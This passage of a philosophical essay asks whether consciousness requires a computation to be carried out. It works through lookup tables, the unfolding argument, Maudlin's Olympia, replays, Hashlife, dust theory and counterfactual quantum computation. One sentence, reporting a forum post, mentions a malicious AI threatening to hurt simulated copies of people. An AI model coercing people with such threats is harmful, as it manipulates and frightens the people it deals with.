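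The odd-or-even computation supports the writer's doubt. One person might fill in the sixteen answers by switching between EVEN and ODD, and another by counting the 1s and checking whether the total is odd or even. Both would produce the same table, so nobody could tell from it which computation had been used. Even if someone could recover Nora's whole program from her table, the table wouldn't be a run of that program.

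### Following the answers back to a conscious source

The table's answers about consciousness are still as good as anyone's, and it would be strange if that were an accident. Yudkowsky's essay "GAZP vs. GLUT" starts from this thought. GLUT is the giant lookup table, and GAZP is his Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle. A zombie behaves just like a conscious person but has no experience, and the table looks like a perfect example. Yudkowsky replies that we should ask how such an improbable object came to exist.

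The small table, with sixteen strings and two possible answers to each, can be filled in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways, and only one is right. If we find the right one, we can assume that somebody worked out the answers or copied them from someone who had. A table that reproduces the conversation of a particular human being is far less likely to arise by luck. Whatever selected it must have been connected to how human beings talk, and Yudkowsky thinks that if we trace talk about consciousness back to its source, we generally find someone conscious. He compares this to a mobile phone, which we don't call a zombie when a speech on the philosophy of mind comes out of it, because there is a person at the other end.

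Suppose first that the engineers make a table for Simone. They scan her brain, run the simulation through every possible interview and write down the replies. The replies can be traced back to Simone, who everyone agrees was conscious, so even someone who thinks that no simulation feels anything can accept Yudkowsky's account of this table. If computational functionalism is true, the many simulated Simones who gave the interviews were conscious too.

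Next, the engineers make a table for Nora by running her in the same way, from the same starting state, through about 8.7 × 10²⁹² interviews. The table's answers come from those runs. If the right computation is enough for consciousness, making the table created all those minds, and nearly all of them spent the interview reading gibberish, since nearly every possible remark is gibberish. Yudkowsky says something similar about a table that covers every possible input to a brain's senses. Computing it would create "uncounted googols of human beings", most of them driven mad by a world that made no sense. A reader commented below his essay that the consciousness was in filling the table, not in looking things up.

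But if the runs weren't conscious, we can trace Nora's answers further back, to the engineers who chose a human genome and taught the first simulated people to speak. The engineers are conscious, so Yudkowsky's principle holds either way. It shows that Nora's answers came from a conscious mind somewhere, but not whether Nora herself was conscious. This gap is easy to overlook with Simone's table, because Simone is one of the conscious people its answers trace back to.

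Finally, suppose that a table with the same entries as Nora's comes about by chance. Yudkowsky says that if the engineers made every possible table and then searched for one that sounded human, something conscious probably did the search. If the philosopher insists that there was no search, Yudkowsky replies that the improbability comes from the philosopher, who specified the lucky result. That explains why the table in the story talks like a person, but not whether such a table would be conscious. His own opinion is that it wouldn't be, because there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. Block takes a similar view of intelligence. He says a table that arose by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent as one that took its programmers years to write.

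Someone who accepts this verdict can still think Swampman is conscious, because the lightning gave him a working brain, while the chance table has only a list.

The calculated and accidental tables for Nora are physically alike, and looking up a reply works the same way in both. So if history makes no difference to what is conscious now, neither lookup involves more experience than the other. With the calculated table, there may have been experience earlier, while the engineers were running her. Whether the experience is past or present matters when the reply is "it hurts now". Over a phone, the person in pain hears the question and answers it. Block points out that a two-way radio works like this too, whereas no signal from the judge ever reaches the people who wrote the table. Nora's stored reply is more like a letter in which a soldier writes that he is cold. He may have been cold when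 he wrote it, but he may not be by the time we read it.

A conscious source also may not have felt what its words report. A novelist with healthy knees can write a convincing complaint about a bad one. If we trace the complaint to its source, we find a conscious author but nobody in pain. Yudkowsky's method explains why the answers sound right. To find out whether anyone felt the pain, we have to look at how the source produced the words, which for Nora means returning to the question of what her computer does.

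### Two networks with the same outputs

Integrated information theory makes consciousness depend more on the inner process than any functionalist theory does, and its critics have argued against it by citing systems that produce the same outputs. A neural network is recurrent if its connections form loops, so that a unit's activity can later affect that same unit. In a feedforward network, signals move only from the input towards the output. The theory measures consciousness by a number, Φ, which is always zero in a feedforward network.

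A recurrent circuit can compute whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s with a single unit that receives its own previous state along with each new digit. For strings of four digits, an engineer can "unfold" this circuit into four units in a row, each of which receives one digit and the state of the unit before it. Given 1, 0, 1, 1, the units take the states ODD, ODD, EVEN and ODD, and the last state is the answer. In the unfolded circuit, no signal returns to a unit it has left, but the circuit gives the same answers as the recurrent one for all sixteen strings.

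Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, generalise the point to whole brains. They rely on theorems which show that both kinds of network can approximate any function from inputs to outputs as closely as one likes, though a feedforward network usually needs many more units. (*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) notes that another method gives an exact match.) Their argument has four premises:

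1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements, which they base on what people report about their experience.
2. For any recurrent system there is a feedforward system with the same outputs for the same inputs, and the other way round.
3. No experiment can tell the two apart unless it measures their inner workings.
4. Scientists can't treat inner workings as a sign of consciousness in advance, because the link between the two is what they are trying to discover.

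Therefore, a theory that bases consciousness on causal structure is false if the feedforward system can be conscious, and untestable if the theory's defenders insist that the system can't be.

Doerig and colleagues also show how to raise Φ without changing any output. They insert a circuit with a high Φ into a feedforward network, followed by a second circuit that reverses the first one's changes to the signals. With a similar method, a network could report seeing a cat while, according to integrated information theory, it was smelling ham.

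Defenders of the theory have long accepted the facts about networks. *Consciousness* (2014) says that a feedforward system which behaved exactly like a human being would be a "perfect" zombie. They dispute how we should judge such a system. According to *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog post about one published reply, they think it fair to count what we know about a human being's internal structure as evidence that she is conscious. Their method is to start with creatures like ourselves, find out which structure accompanies experience in them, and apply the result to other systems.

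*First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) answers that this undermines the theory's starting point. If the structure that constitutes experience can change completely while every report stays the same, experience has no influence on what people say about it. We then have no reason to trust those reports, although the theory's axioms rest on them. The biological naturalist had the same difficulty with Nora's knee, and the comparison with the fuel gauge doesn't help here either.

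### Does the argument spare functionalists?

Doerig and colleagues say that a network's function survives when a recurrent network is unfolded into a feedforward one. On global workspace theory, for example, a piece of information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its other systems. They show how a feedforward network could do this by copying the information from each layer to the next. A functionalist can therefore say that the unfolded network is conscious as well. Researchers distinguish function from structure in different ways, however. Doerig and colleagues argue against recurrent processing theory, which requires loops of neural activity, but Chandaria and colleagues class it as a form of computational functionalism because they count the pattern of causes as part of the computation.

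Unfolding Nora the way the four units were unfolded would require a new copy of her simulated nervous system for every moment of her thirty years. Each state would still cause the next, and different inputs would have led to different states, so the unfolded version is much closer to the full run than to the table. Whether it performs the same computation depends on whether a computation needs the same components to persist, a question that also applies to Kanai and Ma's machine, which never reuses a part. But the theorems also allow feedforward networks that give the right answers without going through anything like her states, and a functionalist can deny that those networks are conscious.

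Once the functionalist does, she has the same problem as the theories under attack. Doerig and colleagues imagine surgeons replacing the part of a woman's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. It sends the same signals to the rest of her brain, and she still says that the rain is music to her ears. If the implant is a lookup table, and tables feel nothing, she may have stopped hearing without noticing, which would put her in Joe's position. The functionalist can reply that the patient still hears, because hearing depends on what the rest of her brain does with the signals. If the surgeons go on to replace the rest with ever larger tables, she will lose both her hearing and her beliefs about it, because on a functionalist view both depend on processing that the tables leave out. So at the end, unlike Joe, she isn't wrong about anything. It is less clear what a functionalist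 should say about the patient halfway through, when she can still form beliefs about the rain but has little left of the processing that made it sound like rain.

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that nearly every theory of consciousness faces a version of this problem. To test a theory, scientists use it to predict, from data about the inside of a system, which experiences the system could be having. Kleiner and Hoel write this set as *pred*(*o*), where *o* is the data from the experiment. The scientists also infer from reports or behaviour which experience the system is having, *inf*(*o*). The theory fails the test if *inf*(*o*) isn't in *pred*(*o*).

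Suppose a scientist replaces the system with one that gives the same reports but works differently inside, so that no experience fits the theory's predictions for both. The scientist infers the same experience from the same reports, so the prediction for at least one system must be a mismatch. For example, a theory may predict that the full run of Nora is in pain and her table isn't. Both report that her knee hurts, so a scientist who relies on these reports infers pain in both, which contradicts the prediction for the table. Kleiner and Hoel mention giant tables only as a less reasonable example, and prefer to use neural networks and general-purpose computers. They prove that if scientists' inferences and a theory's predictions draw on independent data, there is a substitute of this kind for every possible report. They conclude that either the theory is already false or every inference from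 reports is wrong.

A theory can avoid mismatches by basing its predictions entirely on the reports. A behaviourist would say that the table is in pain because it outputs reports of pain, and no experiment could contradict her. Kleiner and Hoel object that such a theory is unfalsifiable for a bad reason, since we know before any experiment that it will pass.

Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, claims to prove that no such substitutes exist for a broad class of functionalist theories, which he calls Level-1. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, has since tried to overcome this objection with a different substitute, the shortest program that gives the same outputs. If a theory gives different results for Nora's program and the shortest one, Hoel counts it as falsified. If it always gives the same result for both, that result depends only on the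 outputs and the theory tells us nothing new. Hoel applies the argument to today's language models. He thinks no testable and informative theory could imply that they are conscious, partly because they don't go on learning as people do.

Both versions assume that if two systems say the same thing, we should infer that they have the same experience. Without that assumption, we could correctly infer experience from Nora's reports but not from her table's, and a theory that distinguished between them could be true. It follows only that a report's reliability depends on what produces it, which anyone who denies that the table is conscious already believes.

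Kleiner and Hoel consider a reply like this, on which scientists should trust only the reports of human beings. They object that it would make us ignore an octopus that behaved as if it were in pain, simply because a theory implied that it wasn't. But a functionalist can take the octopus seriously and still discount the table, just as she discounts a recorded voice saying "I'm cold" because she knows how the machine produces the words and that nothing in it is responding to the cold. This uses knowledge of a system's insides to decide whether to trust it, contrary to the fourth premise of the unfolding argument. Inferences and predictions would then depend partly on the same data, a possibility that Kleiner and Hoel leave open, although they know of no current theory that uses it.

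We don't need a theory of consciousness to deny that a recording is conscious, so denying it seems harmless. It is harder to justify denying that an unfolded brain is conscious just because its signals never loop, since it still works out its answers. A functionalist can therefore deny that the table is conscious without giving defenders of integrated information theory the same excuse for rejecting the unfolded brain. She can say less about the shortest program that talks like Nora, because nobody knows how much of Nora's inner life the program would have to calculate to get her answers right.

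## Does the computation have to be carried out?

Engineers with a recording of an earlier run could reproduce a simulated woman's answers without calculating anything about her. The forum post *Time, Panpsychism, and Substrate Independence* describes an alien who simulates a whole community, including a woman called Mary, on a large computer. The simulation is deterministic, so the same starting state always leads to the same history. The author explains in a comment that Mary and her neighbours have only ever existed in the simulation, so Mary, like Nora, has no original. The alien records everything that Mary thinks, feels and does, then runs the simulation again from the same start. This time the computer inserts the recording instead of calculating Mary. It still calculates her neighbours, and because they say and do exactly what they did before, Mary's recorded replies always fit.

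The post's author thinks that if Mary isn't conscious in the second run, she is a zombie, and that zombies make no sense. But it seems just as absurd for a recording to be conscious. The author concludes that we shouldn't ask which run Mary is conscious in, because there is only one Mary and it makes no difference whether anyone runs the program.

A commenter replies that a zombie in the strict sense is an atom-by-atom duplicate of a conscious person, while the second Mary doesn't even share the first one's computation. On this commenter's view, each stage loses something that could matter to consciousness. Simulating a living person leaves out the physics. Replacing the simulation with a record of her behaviour leaves out what she would have done if things had gone differently. A program that nobody runs leaves out her doing anything at all.

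How much the second Mary lacks depends on what the alien recorded. If the alien recorded only her words and movements, she is like a lookup table with a single path through it, and a functionalist can deny that she is conscious for the same reasons. The harder case is a replay, in which the alien recorded the state of every simulated neuron and the computer goes through those states again. A replay of the odd-or-even computation for 1, 0, 1, 1 goes through ODD, ODD, EVEN, ODD. If someone changes the second digit to a 1, the correct sequence becomes ODD, EVEN, ODD, EVEN, but the replay still goes through the old one. Kanai and Ma would say that the replay doesn't implement the computation, because it matches only the one recorded run.

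But unlike a normal run, a replay has no counterfactual sensitivity, and its states don't cause one another, since each comes from the recording. To find out which of these properties matters, we need a machine that has one without the other.

### Maudlin's lazy machine

The philosopher Tim Maudlin designed one. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, asks how little a machine could physically do while still running the program of a conscious mind. He begins with an ordinary computer called Klara, which he imagines as clockwork. Her memory is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. She reads a trough by lowering a float into it, and writes by filling or draining it. Suppose that Klara has a toothache whenever she runs a certain program on a certain pattern of full and empty troughs. Maudlin then builds a second machine, Olympia, as follows:

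1. He puts the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them during this run. If she returns to a trough, he adds another one further along and joins the two with a pipe, so that they always hold the same.
2. He replaces Klara with an arm that carries a hose and moves along the row once. It fills or empties each trough just as she would have done, but it follows a fixed schedule and takes no account of the water it finds.
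3. He puts a float in each trough and latches it at the level the water should have when the arm arrives. The arm releases the latch as it passes. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays still.
4. He connects each float by a slack chain to a spare copy of Klara. A block of wood between her gears holds her in the state she would have reached at that point. If the water were at the wrong level, the float would move and pull out the block, that Klara would take over, and the arm would stop.

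After the second step, the machine is only a replay. After the fourth, it would respond correctly to any pattern of full and empty troughs, because a Klara would take over at the first difference from the expected pattern. Maudlin therefore counts Olympia as running Klara's program. But when the troughs match the expected pattern, no float moves, every Klara stays frozen, and only the arm moves, travelling along the row.

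This creates a conflict between three claims:

1. Anything that runs the right program on the right data has the toothache while it does so.
2. Nothing has the toothache unless it is performing a computation that isn't trivial.
3. What a system experiences at a given time depends only on its physical activity at that time, so an inert object that doesn't interact with it makes no difference.

The first claim implies that Olympia has a toothache, and the second implies that the arm alone doesn't, because it follows the same schedule whatever the data are. But the same things happen in both cases, so the third claim implies that either both have a toothache or neither does. Maudlin keeps the third claim and rejects the first, which is the sufficiency premise in the argument for Nora.

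Maudlin supports the third claim with two small changes to Olympia. In the first, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each frozen Klara. The metal touches nothing, but it would jam the gears if the wooden block came out, so Olympia no longer has the right counterfactual sensitivity and should lose her toothache. In the second, the chains rust until they would break if a float pulled on them. The toothache should stop on that day, although nothing has pulled on the chains. One could reply that a machine that would have acted differently is engaged in a different physical process. Maudlin answers that if we remove pins from a pinball table that the ball never goes near, the ball rolls along the same path for the same reasons, although it would have rolled differently after a different push.

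The same problem arises with brains. Suppose scientists record every neuron in a person's brain during two short periods and find exactly the same activity, but in between, someone has cut a connection that played no part in either. It would be strange to worry that the person was conscious only the first time. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of objections, says the difficulty is that whether something computes depends on what could have happened, while consciousness seems to depend only on what does happen. It cites the philosopher Colin Klein's remark that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have been active. We wouldn't expect a drug to make someone unconscious by disabling only cells that would have stayed inactive anyway.

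Functionalists have mostly replied that Olympia doesn't perform Klara's computation. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) reports Klein's objection that Olympia is a kind of oracle machine, a computer that gets some of its answers from a source outside its own workings. Her arm's schedule had to come from an earlier run of Klara. Hardcastle argues in *Conscious Computations* that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing something with the actual computations.

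I think replies of this kind succeed. What Klara writes in a trough depends on what she has read in others. The arm also moves from trough to trough, but the water in one trough doesn't affect what the arm does at the next. On Chalmers's definition, a computation needs the right causes as well as the right counterfactuals, and only the spare Klaras could supply those causes. A functionalist can therefore say that Olympia feels nothing while the arm is moving, with or without the Klaras, so the metal and the rust make no difference. The functionalist has to give up the first claim as Maudlin understands it, that a machine runs a program just by being disposed to respond in the right ways. But the functionalist doesn't have to deny that Nora is conscious, because in Nora's computer the number for one neuron helps produce the numbers for others.

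Maudlin's own conclusion is close to this. He has no objection to a conscious brain made of silicon or water pipes, as long as its parts affect one another as neurons do. But he rejects any theory so abstract that it no longer matters what causes what.

### Deleting what won't be used

Olympia shows at most that counterfactual sensitivity isn't enough for consciousness, so it might still be necessary. In 2002 the computer scientist Mark Bishop argued in *Counterfactuals Cannot Count* that it isn't necessary either. Suppose that a robot is conscious because of its program, and that engineers know in advance every input it will receive during some period. One by one, they delete the parts of the program that these inputs will never use. No deletion changes what happens during that period, but the engineers end up with a robot that can only go through one sequence of states. If the first robot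 feels pain and the last doesn't, deleting unused instructions has removed the pain. If the last robot feels pain too, Chalmers can't dismiss Putnam's rock just because it would have gone through the same states whatever the input.

The odd-or-even circuit, for example, has four rules, one for each combination of state and digit. With the string 1, 0, 1, 1, it never receives a 0 while it is in EVEN, so an engineer could delete the rule for that case and the circuit would still go through the same states.

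Bishop's series resembles the one in the fading qualia argument, but Chalmers replies that every system in his own series has the same organisation, whereas each of Bishop's deletions changes it. Chalmers's principle therefore doesn't imply that the last robot feels what the first one felt. Joe's case was strange because a rational man was wrong about his own headache. Bishop's last robot isn't rational, since it would say that its head hurt whatever happened to it, so it wouldn't be strange if it said so and felt nothing.

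This answers the argument from fading qualia, but it doesn't explain how deleting something that was never going to happen could stop a pain. Part of the answer may be that a brain contains much less unused machinery than Bishop's robot does. If we describe Nora's state as a single whole, nearly all of her program's rules go unused, because she will never be in most of the states they cover. But if we describe it neuron by neuron, as Chalmers requires, each neuron uses the same rules over and over. A neuron may need a rule a moment after 10:05 that it doesn't need at 10:05, so the engineers can't just delete the rule. They would have to add a device that blocks each neuron's alternative responses at exactly the moments when it wasn't going to produce them.

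### A replay that does nothing

In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, the neuroscientists Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) simulated a device like this. Their artificial subject has a light sensor, two input nodes and a visual cortex of five neurons, each of which receives signals from three of the others. Green light turns on both input nodes and makes all five neurons fire. Red or blue light turns on only one node, and only one neuron fires. They recorded the voltage of every cortical neuron while the light was green, then played the recording back into the same neurons.

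They did this with a simulated voltage clamp, a device that neuroscientists use to hold a cell at a chosen voltage. The clamp measures the neuron's voltage, compares it with the recording, and injects current only if the two differ. When there was no light, the clamp supplied exactly the current that the input nodes would have supplied. When the light was red, the clamp made up for the node that was off, and all five neurons fired as if the light were green. When the light was green, the voltages already matched the recording, so the clamp injected no current.

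In this last case, the neurons did what they would have done without the clamp, and for the same reasons. But if the light had been red, the clamp would still have made them go through the green pattern. Gidon and colleagues conclude that the clamp had reduced the computation to one fixed sequence of steps. A functionalist would have to say that the subject's experience had changed, although nothing in her brain was different. They see this as a challenge to the idea that consciousness arises from computation.

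They don't claim that five simulated neurons see anything. The small network stands in for whatever computation a reader thinks is responsible for consciousness, and the simulation doesn't measure experience. The simulation adds to Maudlin's and Bishop's work a clear example in which all the actual causes are present and only the alternatives are missing.

A functionalist can answer that the idle clamp doesn't change the computation. Suppose you switch on a lamp just before a timer would have. The lamp would have come on anyway, but you still turned it on. Similarly, the signals between the neurons still make them fire, although the clamp would have made them fire if the signals hadn't come. The neurons also keep their own capacity to respond to other signals, just as a glass is still fragile when it is packed in enough bubble wrap to keep it from breaking. If the computation depends only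 on how the working parts affect one another and what each would do without interference, the clamped brain performs the same computation as before.

This answer seems right to me, though it requires distinguishing the brain from the devices attached to it. It also leaves the functionalist with an awkward question about Bishop's robot, whose parts have really lost their capacities. She can say that losing a few capacities makes no difference while losing all of them does, but then she has to accept that there may be no exact point at which the computation stops.

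*Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*, a 2012 paper in *Cognitive Computation*, presents a case in which even the actual causes are hard to identify. It describes a hypothetical brain running on Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell of a grid changes according to the states of its neighbours. A cell is on at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on now, stays as it is if exactly two are, and is otherwise off. These rules are enough to build a general-purpose computer.

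The cells in this version signal to one another with light, and a projector can shine a recording of an earlier run onto the grid. Without the projector, a cell that is on might give out four times as much light as its neighbours need to detect it. With the projector, the cell gives out twice as much as they need and the projector adds the same amount, so the total is unchanged and either source would be enough alone. Photons of the same wavelength are identical, so there is no fact about which source signalled to the neighbours that the cell was on. The paper concludes that one can blur the distinction between a computation and a recording as much as one likes without changing how the machine physically works, so a purely computational account of consciousness is unsatisfactory.

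But the grid can perform the computation and receive a recording of it at the same time, just as two people pushing a car can both move it even if either could have moved it alone. If someone turned down the cells' own light until it was too weak to detect, only the recording would be left. She could do this one cell at a time, so again there would be no sharp line between performing the computation and only receiving a recording of it. This is a problem for functionalists who, like Chalmers, think that nothing can be a borderline case of consciousness, but less of a problem for those who agree with Mogensen that there are such cases.

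### Skipping steps

A program can also save work by making and reusing recordings. Regehr's *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* discusses Hashlife, a fast method for running the Game of Life. Influence can spread across the grid by at most one cell per step, so the state of an 8 by 8 square determines the middle 4 by 4 cells two steps later, whatever lies outside the square. Hashlife calculates this result once, stores it, and looks it up whenever the same pattern appears again anywhere on the grid. It does the same for larger squares, so that a 16 by 16 square gives the middle 8 by 8 cells four steps later. As the store fills up, the program can jump further ahead without calculating the steps in between, and different parts of the grid can be at different time steps.

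Regehr thinks that if Nora lived in such a grid, she couldn't feel the difference, because the rules of her world would be the same. But he then imagines a simulated universe that is certain to run down to a known final state. The program could replace the universe's first state with its last. He says this differs from Hashlife only in degree, and asks whether it shows that Hashlife can't simulate conscious beings or that we don't need to run simulations at all.

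Neither conclusion follows. Regehr notes in an update that the puzzle resembles the sorites paradox, in which someone removes grains from a heap one at a time. It may be unclear when the heap stops being a heap, but a heap still differs from an empty floor. With Hashlife, it matters what the program skips. A neuron in this grid would take up a huge number of cells, and the program could skip a few steps in a small part of it without affecting any signal the neuron sends. If it skipped a whole minute of Nora's brain activity, nobody would have felt her knee ache during that minute of this run, though someone may have felt it earlier, when the program first worked out the result. If it jumped straight to the end, it would skip her whole life. One of Regehr's readers points out that we also couldn't learn from such a jump what had happened in between. The engineers couldn't tell from a cold,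 uniform final state whether Nora had a sore knee at thirty.

She would never notice a missing minute, but that doesn't show that she experienced it. Noticing takes computational steps, and the program would have skipped those too. Afterwards she would remember the minute just as ready-made Nora remembers her birthdays.

Regehr also describes a method called Time Warp, which can have the opposite effect. It divides the simulation among several processors and lets some of them run ahead. If a message then arrives that should have affected an earlier moment, the program goes back and recalculates everything from that moment. A simulated person might break her leg twice, or break it in a stretch of history that the program later discards. If consciousness depends on carrying out the computation, she felt the pain each time, even if the final history contains no trace of it.

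### Programs that nobody runs

Regehr prefers the view that every system mathematics can describe already exists, so simulations only let us look at some of them. The post about Mary tentatively takes a similar view. Kochanski's *On Not Simulating a Universe* gives the simplest argument that running a program makes no difference to the people in it. He produced two 80-digit numbers by tossing coins and added them up on 25 January 2004. Almost certainly, nobody had ever added them before, but their sum had always been the same, and he only found out what it was. A computer program is a long series of calculations, so the result of its ten-millionth step is also the same whether or not anyone runs it. He concludes that everything in a simulated universe, including who loves and fights whom, is independent of whether anyone runs the simulation.

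Applied to Nora, the argument needs three premises:

1. The result of every step of Nora's program is fixed, whether or not anyone runs it.
2. At some step, the result is a state that would be a pain in Nora's knee if a machine were running the program.
3. If a calculation has a result that would be an experience in a running machine, then that experience exists even if no machine ever runs it.

Therefore, Nora's pain exists, whether or not anyone runs her program.

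The first premise is true of any deterministic program, and a functionalist accepts the second. The third moves from a fact about a calculation to the existence of an experience, and the example of Bob and Carol doesn't support that step. There is a fact about which states the odd-or-even circuit would go through if someone gave it a million 1s, but it doesn't follow that any circuit has gone through them. The first two premises imply only that Nora *would* be in pain if someone ran her.

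A defender of the third premise may object that the whole sequence of Nora's states exists as a mathematical object, just as the number seven does. Even if it does, that isn't enough for a computational functionalist, who says that a mind exists when something *performs* the right computation. In the mathematical sequence, each state follows from the one before as a theorem follows from axioms, but the states aren't events and nothing brings them about. So one can believe that Nora will be conscious when the machine runs without believing that she already is.

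Accepting the third premise means giving up much more. If calculations don't have to be carried out, then presumably brains don't have to exist either, and your last headache would have existed even if you had never been born. Every other possible experience would exist as well, including those of someone who has been exactly like you until now and whose world dissolves into chaos in the next second. It would be hard to explain why you should expect your world not to do the same. One of Regehr's readers objects that if I punch you and want to know whether it hurt, it doesn't help to tell me that the multiverse contains every possible punch that hurts.

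Kochanski doesn't accept this result. He argues that if all possible worlds exist, for every choice you make there is a world exactly like this one up to that moment in which you choose the opposite. He admits this isn't a contradiction, but says it goes against our experience of ourselves as people who act. He concludes that some worlds must have a reality that most simulations lack, and hints that this reality might come from God. But a simulation that nobody has run lacks something much more ordinary, since its computation hasn't been carried out.

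Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. A simulated man counts to ten and notices nothing unusual, even though computers far apart are calculating his states in pieces and out of order. He reasons that if the time and place of each piece don't matter, the pieces of his life might be scattered anywhere in the universe, like dust, and would make up a conscious life without any computer. Readers call this dust theory.

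The problem arises before the story reaches the dust, when the computer produces the states out of order. A computer calculates each state from the one before, so it can't calculate the hundredth before the ninety-ninth unless it has some other way of finding it. If it produces the states in the wrong order, something must normally have calculated them in the right order already, and the man's apparent life is a replay. The experience, if there was one, may have happened during the first calculation. In the dust, there was no such calculation, and no piece depends on any other. A commenter on the post about Mary adds that dust theory assumes an experience can exist in a single instant. What we experience as the present lasts roughly 0.025 to 0.25 seconds, which may take thousands or millions of steps, so there may be a limit to how finely one can divide a conscious life.

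*The Cacophony Hypothesis*, another forum post, argues that nothing needs to be run, because what a computer simulates depends on how we interpret its data. The computer's ones and zeros simulate a person only when we read them by certain rules, and there are infinitely many other rules. The data can be as simple as we like if the rules supply the rest. In the extreme case, the data are a single 1 and the rule is that 1 stands for the whole of Alice's life. The post concludes that if any simulation can produce a consciousness, then every possible simulation is going on everywhere all the time, and running another one adds nothing. This offers some comfort to people whom a malicious AI threatens with hurting a simulated copy of them, because under a different rule the same ones and zeros are a copy that the AI is rewarding.

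This is Putnam's argument about the rock with the causes left out. A computer's voltages change one another whether or not anyone reads them, but the rule that turns a 1 into Alice's life is a mathematical function, and nothing applies it. A reader of the post proposes a practical test: you can use a real simulation of your friend Alice to find out her favourite flavour of ice cream. You can't learn this from a pebble because, as with the rock, you would first have to simulate Alice somewhere else. The reader suggests that a genuine simulation should make such facts easier to prove. Another reader objects that whether something is a simulation might then depend on the observer, just as a description in Chinese is useful only to someone who reads Chinese. The first replies that the proof exists even if you don't know the language. The test is a good way to spot fake simulations, but it works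 because in a real one the computer has done the calculating.

### An answer from a computer that stays off

Quantum physics provides a way to learn a program's answer when, in a certain sense, the program hasn't run. Musser (2019), in *Schrödinger's Zombie*, explains the idea with an interferometer. A half-silvered mirror splits a photon's route into two paths, and a second one brings the paths together in front of two detectors. If both paths are open, the photon always reaches the same detector, because it behaves like a wave that takes both paths and whose two parts cancel out on the way to the other detector.

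Now suppose something blocks one path. Half the time, the photon hits it. The rest of the time, the photon takes the open path and is equally likely to reach either detector, because no second part of the wave cancels the first. So a quarter of the time, the normally silent detector clicks and reveals an obstacle that the photon hasn't hit. The physicists Avshalom Elitzur and Lev Vaidman imagined using this to detect a bomb so sensitive that a single photon would set it off. In 1998 Richard Jozsa proposed replacing the bomb with a computer that the photon switches on.

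Mitchison and Jozsa (2000), in *Counterfactual Computation*, describe a better method that works in cycles. Suppose that the engineers want to know whether Nora will say that her knee hurts, and that the program outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. They start with the switch off. In each of *N* cycles, they turn it slightly towards on, by an angle of θ = π/2*N*. This puts it in a superposition, a quantum combination of the two positions:

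cos θ |off⟩ + sin θ |on⟩

Then they wait for as long as the program would take, and measure its output.

If the answer is yes, there is a small probability, sin² θ, that the output is 1. In that case the program has run, and they stop. Otherwise the measurement puts the switch back to off, and they begin the next cycle. The probability that this happens every time is

(cos π/2*N*)²ᴺ

If the answer is no, the output is 0 whether or not the program runs, so the measurement doesn't disturb the switch. The small turns add up, and after *N* cycles the switch is fully on. If the engineers find it off at the end, they know that Nora would say yes, although the program hasn't run.

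The probability of getting a yes in this way is only 0.25 with two cycles, but it rises to 0.78 with ten and about 0.976 with a hundred. So if her answer is yes and the engineers use a hundred cycles, the risk that the program will run is about 2.4 per cent.

They can't get both answers so cheaply. If she would say no, the method tells them so, but only by running her. Mitchison and Jozsa prove that every method has a limit of this kind. Let *p*₁ be the probability of learning a yes without running the program, if the answer is yes, and *p*₀ the probability of learning a no without running it, if the answer is no. Then

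*p*₀ + *p*₁ ≤ 1

A computer that stays off behaves the same way whatever its answer would have been. So the probability of the outcomes that reveal a yes and the probability of those that reveal a no cannot add up to more than 1.

They also prove that the number of cycles, *N*, must grow without limit as the sum approaches 1. If only a yes can be obtained without a run, and the probability of obtaining it that way is 1 − ε, then *N* must be at least log₂((1 − ε)/ε). A probability of 99 per cent therefore requires at least seven cycles, although the method above needs about 250. The computer must still be present and in working order, and each cycle lasts as long as a run, so the engineers save no time.

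In 2006 a team led by the physicist Paul Kwiat built a small version that searched a set of four items. According to Musser, the computer ran half the time. A quarter of the time the result was uninformative, and in the remaining quarter the team got part of the answer without running it. The team also proposed a more elaborate method that was supposed to give every possible answer without a run. Mitchison and Jozsa, in *The limits of counterfactual computation*, reply that it does so for only one answer, and *The Impossibility of the Counterfactual Computation for all Possible Outcomes* also denies that it works for all of them. *Counterfactual computation revisited* defends the proposal, but concedes that some of the method's results don't count as counterfactual under a definition that excludes any result with a possible history that includes a run. It questions this definition because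 the histories that include a run can cancel one another out. The two sides agree about the mathematics but disagree about what it means for the computer not to have run.

The physicist Adam Brown asked what would follow if the program were a conscious mind. According to Musser, who heard his talk in 2019, Brown said that you could predict what someone would do without simulating them. You would learn the decisions of a mind that had no experience and had never existed. Brown also saw a use for the limit on getting both answers. The engineers could let an output of 1 mean that Nora's life would be miserable. If her life would be miserable, they would very probably find out without making her live it. Otherwise, the program would run. Brown suggested that God could have used this method to create a world with more good than evil without first simulating the bad worlds.

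In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson imagines putting a yes-or-no question to a simulation of your brain. Each query gives the "on" state an amplitude of ε, and so a probability of ε², and there are 1/ε queries. If your answer is yes, the total probability that the simulation ever runs is (1/ε) × ε² = ε, which can be made as small as we like. Yet your answer still reaches the outside world. Aaronson asks whether anyone is conscious in this case and, if so, whether you were conscious only in the small part of the quantum state in which the simulation ran or the whole system was conscious. He doesn't settle this, but he goes on to explore a physical requirement for consciousness that such a brain might not meet.

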